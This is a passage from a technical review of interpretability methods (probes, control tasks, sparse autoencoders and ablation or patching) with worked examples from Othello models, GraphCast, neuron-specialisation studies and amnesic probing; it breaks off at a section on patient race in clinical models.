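| Ancestor of mab114 | 1.26 | 6,837 | 1.26 | 176 | 2.86 | 175 |
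| medi8852 | 1.76 | 1,420 | 1.61 | 119 | 3.72 | 87 |
| Ancestor of medi8852 | 1.16 | 8,668 | 1.21 | 173 | 3.65 | 94 |

AbLang2 predicted both ancestors with near certainty, but so did Sapiens, and any model trained on many of an ancestor's descendants should score that ancestor as typical. The drops are better evidence of memorisation, because AbLang2's drop was about six times as large for each ancestor as for the mature antibody, while the other models' drops were at most 2.5 times as large. McCarter and colleagues suggest that the attempt to remove the bias concentrated it in narrow peaks around the germline sequences.

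AbLang2's scores around the two ancestors had correlations of −0.09 and −0.35 with those of DASM, a model that estimates which mutations natural selection favours while controlling for germline bias. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.52 for ESM2, and both were close to zero for Sapiens.

The evidence comes from only two ancestors, and McCarter and colleagues did not retrain AbLang2 on different data. ESM2's results suggest that the antibody data are responsible, but ESM2 also differs from AbLang2 in size and training method.

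The flaw is also confined to a small region. McCarter and colleagues advise against using such a model for framework mutations near an ancestral sequence, but recommend AbLang2 for antibody engineering in general. In their laboratory tests that started from a candidate antibody and used no experimental results to guide the design, AbLang2 and ESM2 produced the highest shares of antibodies that could be made and that bound their target.

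## Reading assumptions from a model's internal activity

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' outputs. A researcher with white-box access can also read the activations between input and output, which sometimes contain information that doesn't appear in the answer. The two main tools for reading them are probes and sparse autoencoders.

### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a network represents a piece of its input as a list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

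$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher records the network's activations on inputs with known labels and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe trained to detect whether a text is about American rules has weights $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A text with activations $(2, 1)$ scores $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which gives a probability of 0.82. A text with activations $(0, 2)$ scores $-2$, which gives 0.12. With more than two labels, the probe has a set of weights for each label and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways.

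### Checking what the probe itself has learned

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, so a probe can learn a lot on its own. It might memorise that the activations for "IRS" go with the label "United States", even if the network has no general representation of countries.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control, they gave each word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

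$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Activations | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
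| ELMo's word vectors passed through untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second gives higher selectivity (the gap between accuracy on real and random labels), possibly because the first layer makes it easier for the probe to identify each word and look up its usual part of speech.

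High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded just by memorising a label for each word, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts, which need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate activations that led to success from those that led to failure. Success rates varied with an activation's position, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

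Selectivity also depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights, which shouldn't happen if that accuracy measures only the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. So no fixed selectivity threshold can establish that a probe is trustworthy.

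### Reading an Othello board

Othello is a convenient test case because anyone can work out the correct board from the list of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input listed the squares played but not the state of the board. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this low error rate, because a copy trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

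Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes reached up to 98.3% accuracy, compared with about 75% when trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes never reached 80%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes of the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were colours.

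A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a square that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $m \times t$. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ separately. A linear probe can then calculate only a score of the form

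$$s = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$$

To identify colours, this score must be positive when the disc is black, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and negative when it is white, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. But the two black scores sum to $2\gamma$, and so do the two white ones, so no choice of weights can make one sum positive and the other negative. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product, which is why it succeeded with either set of labels.

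A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. Guessing the colours of the rest would bring its accuracy to about 76%, close to the actual result.

Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful to the network because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The rules therefore depend on whose disc it is, not on its colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this argument and reports that the linear probe works even on a network with a single layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports accurate linear probes with the same labels on networks trained on variants of the game.

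Some squares are easy to guess, so even 98% could overstate how much of the board a probe has read. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses where the players put their discs but doesn't calculate any flips. The nonlinear probe with colour labels closed only 45% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, while the linear probe with "mine" and "yours" labels closed 92%.

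Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probe reads. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, as if a disc had been flipped, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the network does use these directions to choose moves.

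### Why a readable board may not guide new learning

In fine-tuning experiments by Vafa and colleagues, similar Othello networks predicted legal moves but didn't generalise from the board when they learned new tasks. The two results seem to conflict. The choice of labels can't explain the conflict, because the inductive bias probe tests only whether two lists of moves lead to the same board, and that doesn't depend on whether we call a square "black" or "mine".

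The results may be compatible because the two tests provide very different amounts of supervision. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples, with a label for every square. That is enough to find the board among 512 activations even if other information is more prominent. A network fine-tuned on 100 examples, each with a single label, gets no indication that the label depends on the board, so it may rely on anything in its activations that fits the labels.

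Suppose one activation is $\pm 10$ depending on which moves are legal, and another is $\pm 1$ depending on who owns a certain square. In a few training examples the two always have the same sign, and either would predict the label. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weight on each activation in proportion to the activation's size. If both weights start at zero, the first ends up ten times as large as the second. Since it also multiplies an activation ten times as large, the first activation has 100 times as much influence on the prediction. In a new case where the signs differ, the prediction will follow the legal moves, even though a probe with enough labelled examples could read the square's owner perfectly.

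The Othello experiments don't establish that this happened, but it fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that their networks tended to group boards by legal moves. The activations also contain other information, such as which discs have just flipped, which Nanda and colleagues could read with a linear probe.

The network may also be able to choose moves without using the whole board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions at that stage,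 so the network probably combines both methods.

Vafa and colleagues also trained their own networks, so part of the disagreement could come from differences between the networks. Even if both results held for a single network, they wouldn't contradict each other, because a network can use the board to choose its next move without using it to interpret a few new examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

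A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label, and Li and colleagues' colour labels show how easily a researcher can choose the wrong description. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem at first, because it needs no labels. It learns to rewrite the activations $h$ as a longer list of latents $z$, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

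ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active latents. Another version keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a trained autoencoder has three latents with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, $b$ and $c$ are zero, and only the largest latent stays active. For the activations $(3, 4)$, the latents are 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. The autoencoder keeps the third and reconstructs the activations exactly, as $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. For the activations $(3, 0)$, the latents are 3, 0 and 1.8, so it keeps the first and again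 reconstructs the activations exactly.

The first neuron has the value 3 in both cases, so its value can't be used to distinguish them, but the latents' values can. If the third latent were active mainly during storms, a researcher might call it the storm latent, but would still have to test that interpretation.

### Storms and sea ice in GraphCast

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this method to GraphCast, a DeepMind forecasting model trained on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points, each with 512 activations per layer. The main autoencoder was trained on activations from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers and had 4,096 latents, 32 of which could be active at each point.

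Some latents varied with the time of day or the season, and others were active in places with heavy rain. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not one of GraphCast's variables. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model inferred the ice from other conditions, but acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. Because sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, a latent that responded to something else seasonal near the poles could look much the same.

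They repeated the procedure on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, a control similar to random labels. The copy's latents also had daily and yearly cycles, which must have come from the weather data. But the copy's latents mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained model's corresponded more closely to weather patterns. Some of the trained model's latents followed the layout of its internal grid, so a latent can also reflect a model's design.

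To match latents to known phenomena, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which volunteers had marked extreme weather. They fitted a separate probe for each latent, with that latent as its only input. They scored each probe by F1, which balances the share of detections that are correct against the share of events detected and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best latent for tropical cyclones scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. A probe that combined all 512 neurons would have been a harder baseline.

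The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because a single neuron already scored 0.30. No latent scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a weather system stays in place and diverts others around it. GraphCast might not represent blocking at all, or it might spread the information over many latents.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone latent during ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At every step they multiplied the latent by a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the other activations unchanged. Higher multipliers produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre, and lower ones did the opposite. At 1.5, the storm grew unchecked, which was physically unrealistic. At the other values, it kept roughly to its usual path and weakened over land. Other cyclones responded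 similarly.

For moderate changes to the latent, wind speed and pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires around a storm's eye. This could mean that the latent captures a coherent idea of a cyclone, but MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers might instead have corrected the effects of a crude edit. Either way, the edits show that the latent has a causal effect on the forecast, which its match with the storm maps couldn't show.

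### Less success with a general physics model

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) got much less clear results when they applied the same tools to Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on nineteen kinds of physical simulation. They chose a simple kind, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and form swirls. Their autoencoder had 22,528 latents, too many to inspect by hand, so they ranked them by how closely each one's total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

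The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in the reference simulation. But about 10% of latents (6% according to one caption) passed a significance threshold that only 1% should pass by chance, so correlation with enstrophy didn't single out a few important latents. The threshold may also have been too low. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set it by shuffling the enstrophy values, which destroys any gradual trend, so a latent that merely rose or fell steadily during the simulation could have passed.

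Some latents marked similar regions in two different simulations at an early time step, but the resemblance disappeared later. In a third simulation, even the top latents showed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that Walrus might blur the flow or spread its representation over many weakly active latents. The first explanation is doubtful for their set-up, because they gave Walrus the correct simulated flow before every prediction, so its errors couldn't build up in its input. They also warn that the cause may be the autoencoder or their choice of a single layer. With more than 20,000 latents, researchers can easily find a few that confirm their expectations.

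The two experiments also differed in ways that favoured GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette could compare each latent with maps of predefined events, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked latents by one number per time step, which contains no information about location. Weather models also deal with one domain, whereas Walrus uses the same layers for plasma, sound and fluids. The latents in Walrus could be meaningful but correspond to nothing physicists have named. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald didn't test the effect of changing any latents, although they mention that other researchers have steered Walrus by a different method.

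Cheon (2026) objects more generally to using standard autoencoders on physical models, arguing in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that these autoencoders assume activations are sums of separate features and apply the same simple on-off rule to every latent. Weather doesn't necessarily work this way, since a phenomenon may appear only past some threshold or stop growing once fully developed. If a model represents a phenomenon that way, a standard autoencoder might split it between latents or miss it. An auditor who finds no latent for a phenomenon therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

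### From information to assumption

A well-controlled probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information. To call that information an assumption, an auditor would also have to show that it appears when the prompt contains no evidence for it and that it affects the model's answer.

Suppose an auditor trains a probe to predict a country from a model's activations, using texts that name one, then applies it to "unemployment insurance and its coverage". The probe gives the United States a probability of 0.82. This score alone doesn't show that the model assumes an American setting, because the probe outputs probabilities for every input, even one whose activations contain nothing about countries. It might be responding to the English language, or to a topic that appeared mostly in American texts in its training data. Even if the model does represent the United States at that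 point, its answer could still compare several countries. To find out whether the answer depends on the information the probe detects, the auditor has to change or erase that information and run the model again.

An assumption may also lie in how a model uses its activations, where a probe for the relevant fact won't detect it. For example, the probe that Vo and colleagues used on pictures of mammals could distinguish four legs from five, but it couldn't show whether the model was biased toward four.

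## Removing parts of a model to test what it needs

A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on information that a probe can read from its activations by removing that information, or the neurons that seem to process it, and running the model again. The researcher must replace the removed activations with other values, and the choice of values can change the measured effect severalfold.

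### What to put in an activation's place

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with its value on a slightly changed input.

Suppose a neuron has the value 10 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 8 when it is singular, and the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals that value minus 9. For "The keys on the table", the preference is +1, so the model writes "are". Patching in the value from "The key on the table" gives −1, so the model writes "is". Mean ablation gives 0, so the model favors neither verb. Zero ablation gives −9, a much stronger preference for "is" than any real sentence would produce.

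Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a model's activations are seldom exactly zero. A model may therefore fail after zero ablation only because its later layers don't work properly with such an unusual value. Mean ablation is less disruptive but can cause the same problem. Patching uses values that occur naturally, but those values are evidence for a different answer, so a patched model may fail because they push it toward that answer.

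### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, has about 2.5 million neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. To patch them one at a time, a researcher would have to run the model 2.5 million times for every example. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each of the two inputs and one calculation of gradients:

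$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{changed}}) \times \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$ is how quickly that preference changes with the activation. For the neuron in the example, the activations differ by 2 and the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 2. Patching lowers the preference by the same amount, from +1 to −1.

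The estimate can be wrong when the relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose the preference rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 5 and then stays level. Patching the activation from 10 to 0 would lower the preference by 5, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Hanna and colleagues use a version called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points between the two inputs. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 10 gives the correct effect of 5.

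### Neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues used the simpler version to find the neurons that matter most for each of their 46 tasks. They added up each neuron's attributions over all the examples of a task and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and patched those neurons with their values from that task's changed inputs. This direct test can confirm that the selected neurons matter, but it can't find important neurons that attribution patching missed.

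The introduction gives average drops of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on others. The table breaks these down by domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Its neurons patched, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons patched, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons patched, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
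| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall average mostly reflects formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), because the 20 tasks in that domain make up 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. For social reasoning, neither difference between domains was statistically significant.

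Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with all three kinds of replacement. Each cell below shows the drop on other tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Patching | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
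| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is the same with every method, but the drops are much smaller when the replacement doesn't push the model toward a wrong answer. With mean ablation, the model lost only 8 points on formal reasoning and less than 2 on physical reasoning. The large drops therefore show that these neurons can mislead the model about their domain, but not that the model needs them to work in it.

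The specialisation is also a matter of degree. When Han and colleagues widened the selection from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% for tasks in the same domain and 10.2% for tasks in different domains. Patching that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and by about 17 points outside it.

### Checking that the tasks didn't create the pattern

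Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which alone might make their neurons overlap. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the groups based on neurons scored 0.78, while the best groups based on prompts scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after a statistical correction for similar wording. But the link between domain and overlap was much weaker when the correction used the most sophisticated measure of similarity than when it used cruder ones, so wording may explain part of the pattern.

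The study also looked for the pattern in GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. An item counted as correct only if the model got both versions right, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning, because it usually gave both versions the same answer. The overlap between its neurons was 2.7 times as large within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to about 1.6 and was barely significant.

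So the same tasks and method don't produce the full pattern in a model that can't do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. It has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so its top 0.1% is only about 37, and chance can easily affect the overlap between sets that small. Han and colleagues measured overlap in GPT-2 but didn't ablate its neurons.

### Unusually active neurons

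Hanna and colleagues doubt some of the earlier evidence for specialised neurons. They criticise a 2024 experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who adapted a brain-imaging method called a localiser. It selects the neurons whose activations differ most between two kinds of text, in this case sentences and lists of non-words. Zeroing these neurons damaged the model's language abilities.

But some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A localiser is likely to select them just because their values are large, and even rounding those values can break the model. The damage might therefore have come from zeroing a few neurons that the model needs for everything.

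The results of Han and colleagues largely answer this objection. A neuron with a huge but constant activation has the same value on both inputs, so its attribution is zero and replacing its value with the one from the changed input would do no harm. If the selected neurons were necessary for everything, patching them should have damaged tasks in other domains much more than it did.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested a localiser for grammar more directly in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using 67 grammatical phenomena and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they split the sentences in half and used each half separately to select the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The two selections overlapped by 63–95%. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled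 them "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%. This suggests that the localiser was not just selecting unusually active units, which should have turned up in both halves whatever the labels were.

Zeroing the units the localiser selected lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76% for DeepSeek to 20.91% for Gemma. The units for three kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, overlapped substantially, but those for other kinds of grammatical rule often didn't. A localiser can therefore find units that a model uses for grammar, but the model may not use a single set of units for all of grammar.

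### Whether language has a mechanism of its own

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that can perform a task when everything outside the set receives activations from a changed input. Replacing the outside activations tests whether the parts in the circuit are sufficient for the task, whereas ablating those parts tests only whether they are necessary. The researchers found circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for ten tasks, five about grammar and words and five about reasoning and knowledge. Each circuit had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

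The circuits for different language tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, where 1 means identical circuits. The median overlap between a language task and a reasoning or knowledge task was only slightly lower, at 0.11. But circuits performed better on other tasks of their own kind. A circuit for one language task had a median score of 0.11 on another, where 1 matches the full model, compared with 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds of task. Hanna and colleagues conclude that there is no single language region but that language tasks may share some mechanisms.

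Part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues probably comes from how much of the model each group selected. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance has to include parts that many tasks use, and every circuit in these experiments contained all the feed-forward layers. Han and colleagues also found little separation between domains once they selected 5% of neurons. Their stronger result is for the few top-ranked neurons in much larger models.

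### Social reasoning

The evidence for specialised neurons is weakest for social reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested localisers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They looked for social units by comparing activations on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, and for mathematical units by comparing activations on hard and easy arithmetic.

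Zeroing the top 1% of units did no more damage than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage. On all three tests of social reasoning, zeroing the mathematical units did more damage than zeroing the social units.

Han and colleagues answer this for mathematics but only partly for social reasoning. They used hundreds or thousands of items per task rather than ten stories, and selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Patching social neurons harmed social tasks more than patching the top neurons of other domains did, the reverse of what Jamaa and colleagues found, but the difference wasn't significant. They didn't test random or least active neurons. The top neurons of other domains are a demanding comparison because they are important for something, but they don't show how much damage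 patching an arbitrary set of the same size would do.

The boundary of the social domain is also uncertain. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the same machinery to reason about people's minds and to understand pragmatics, the meaning a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Accuracy on reasoning about minds also predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than scores on general language tests did.

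Both abilities might improve just because models get better at everything, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran localiser experiments, using far more stories than Jamaa and colleagues had. Tsvilodub's team describes the combined results as "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share machinery.

Han and colleagues don't address whether pragmatics and social reasoning share neurons. Their language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word meanings, but not pragmatics. Shared neurons would be compatible with their results, but would mean that the line between language and social reasoning depends on which language tasks a researcher includes.

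### Machinery is not yet an assumption

As the introduction explained, a model can have domain-specific neurons without having a default assumption. To find an assumption, a researcher would have to leave a fact out of the prompt, record what the model fills in, and check whether ablating the neurons changes what the model fills in.

If a model stays accurate after an auditor removes certain neurons, the auditor shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't use them, because other neurons may contain the same information. The same problem arises when an auditor tries to remove a direction that a probe has found.

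### Why deleting a probe's direction isn't enough

A common experiment trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses and measures the model's accuracy. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy after removing part of a model as evidence that the model needs the information in that part, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still in the model after the removal.

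Deleting the direction a probe uses doesn't always remove the information the probe reads. Suppose two activations both contain the same fact $y$, which is either +1 or −1, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first. Its direction is $(1, 0)$, and deleting it leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second activation. If the model's later layers use the first activation, accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still available. If they use only the second, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model may depend entirely on $y$.

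(A probe that gave both activations equal weight would have the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and deleting that would remove both copies at once. In a real layer, one direction rarely captures everything.)

Jiang tested this on 60 small networks of five designs. Some performed a task called parity, which meant outputting, after each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Others counted open brackets or tracked a sequence of rearrangements. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the networks. For tasks with more than two possible answers, the probe used several directions, and a new probe's accuracy still recovered after Jiang deleted them all.

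### Deleting everything a linear probe can read

A researcher can remove the information more thoroughly by deleting the probe's direction, training a new probe on what remains, deleting its direction too, and continuing until no linear probe does better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. In the example, the second round would delete $(0, 1)$ and leave $(0, 0)$. The researcher then removes the subspace spanned by the deleted directions from the activations while the model runs.

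Elazar and colleagues had already combined this procedure with a test of the model's behaviour in 2021, under the name amnesic probing. Jiang's additions are mainly checks that make the results easier to interpret and compare. The full test has five steps:

1. Train the probe on exactly the activations that the ablation will change. In some Mamba software, a layer returns its own output separately from the running total it adds to, so it is easy to read one and edit the other by mistake.
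2. Delete the probe's direction and train a new probe on the result. If the new probe succeeds, the deletion can't show whether the model needs the information.
3. Continue deleting directions until a new probe performs at chance, or until a fixed limit.
4. Delete the whole subspace in the running model, and separately delete random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.
5. Report both drops in accuracy, along with what a new probe can still read.

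Jiang applied the test to two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning four copies of each on every task. The drops in the table are relative, where 0 is no loss and 1 is a fall to chance. A model with 99% accuracy on parity, where chance is 50%, would fall to about 64% with a relative drop of 0.71 and to about 55% with a drop of 0.89.

| Model | Task | Directions deleted, on average | New probe's accuracy (%) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
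|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 140 | 53.8 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 255 | 63.5 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M | Bracket depth | 256 | 42.0 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M | Bracket depth | 256 | 49.2 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

Deleting a single direction had suggested that neither model needed the parity information. Pythia's largest average drop was only 3.6 percentage points, and it varied widely between copies. The small networks gave a similar contrast. Deleting one direction cost them at most 4.9% on parity and on the rearrangement task, while deleting the subspace produced relative drops of at least 0.78 in nine out of ten combinations of task and design. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the designs on parity, which is hard to reconcile with that maximum.)

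The bracket results show why the random subspaces matter. Each of these models has 768 activations per layer, so deleting 256 directions removes a third of the layer, and removing any third does some damage. Pythia lost 0.418 under random deletion, nearly half of what it lost when Jiang deleted the readable directions.

### Limits of the test

The deletion was often incomplete. In the pretrained models, a new probe's performance fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before Jiang reached the limit of 256 directions. He treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete deletion. The drops also varied a lot between copies of the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

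A random subspace is an imperfect control. The readable directions may also contain other information that the model needs, while a random subspace of the same size may contain little that the model uses. The loss of the target information therefore may not explain the whole difference between the two drops in performance.

The parity results are also less surprising than they look. They come mostly from the last layer of the small networks and the last two or three layers of the pretrained ones. After that point, the models do little more than a roughly linear calculation that turns the activations into an answer, and this will usually fail if no linear probe can recover the parity there. The bracket task provides better evidence because Jiang deleted directions after the first of a small transformer's four layers, leaving three that could have made up for the loss. Deleting 32 readable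 directions still produced a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random ones.

A linear method also misses information that a network stores nonlinearly. In one small Mamba network, a new probe performed almost at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved parity. Other researchers have tried to erase nonlinear information, but blocking one kind of nonlinear probe didn't reliably block another.

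The test doesn't show where a model performs a computation either. On the bracket task, a probe read the answer best from Pythia's last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. An auditor who tested only the most readable layer would have missed the layer where deletion did the most damage.

Deleting information may also make a model fall back on a default, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor deletes all the information about countries that a linear probe can detect, and the model still answers a question about unemployment insurance as if it were about the United States. The model might not use that information, or it might use it and fall back on the United States without it. The auditor could learn more by repeating the test with a prompt that names Canada. If the answer changes from Canadian to American rules after this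 deletion, but not after the deletion of a random subspace, the model was using the information and its default is probably the United States.

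## Patient race in clinical language models

Researchers have looked for assumptions about patients' race in hospital notes and in models' word predictions, activations and final answers. Much of this work uses MIMIC, a group of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so some of the patterns may be specific to that hospital's patients and staff.

### Notes that reveal race without naming it

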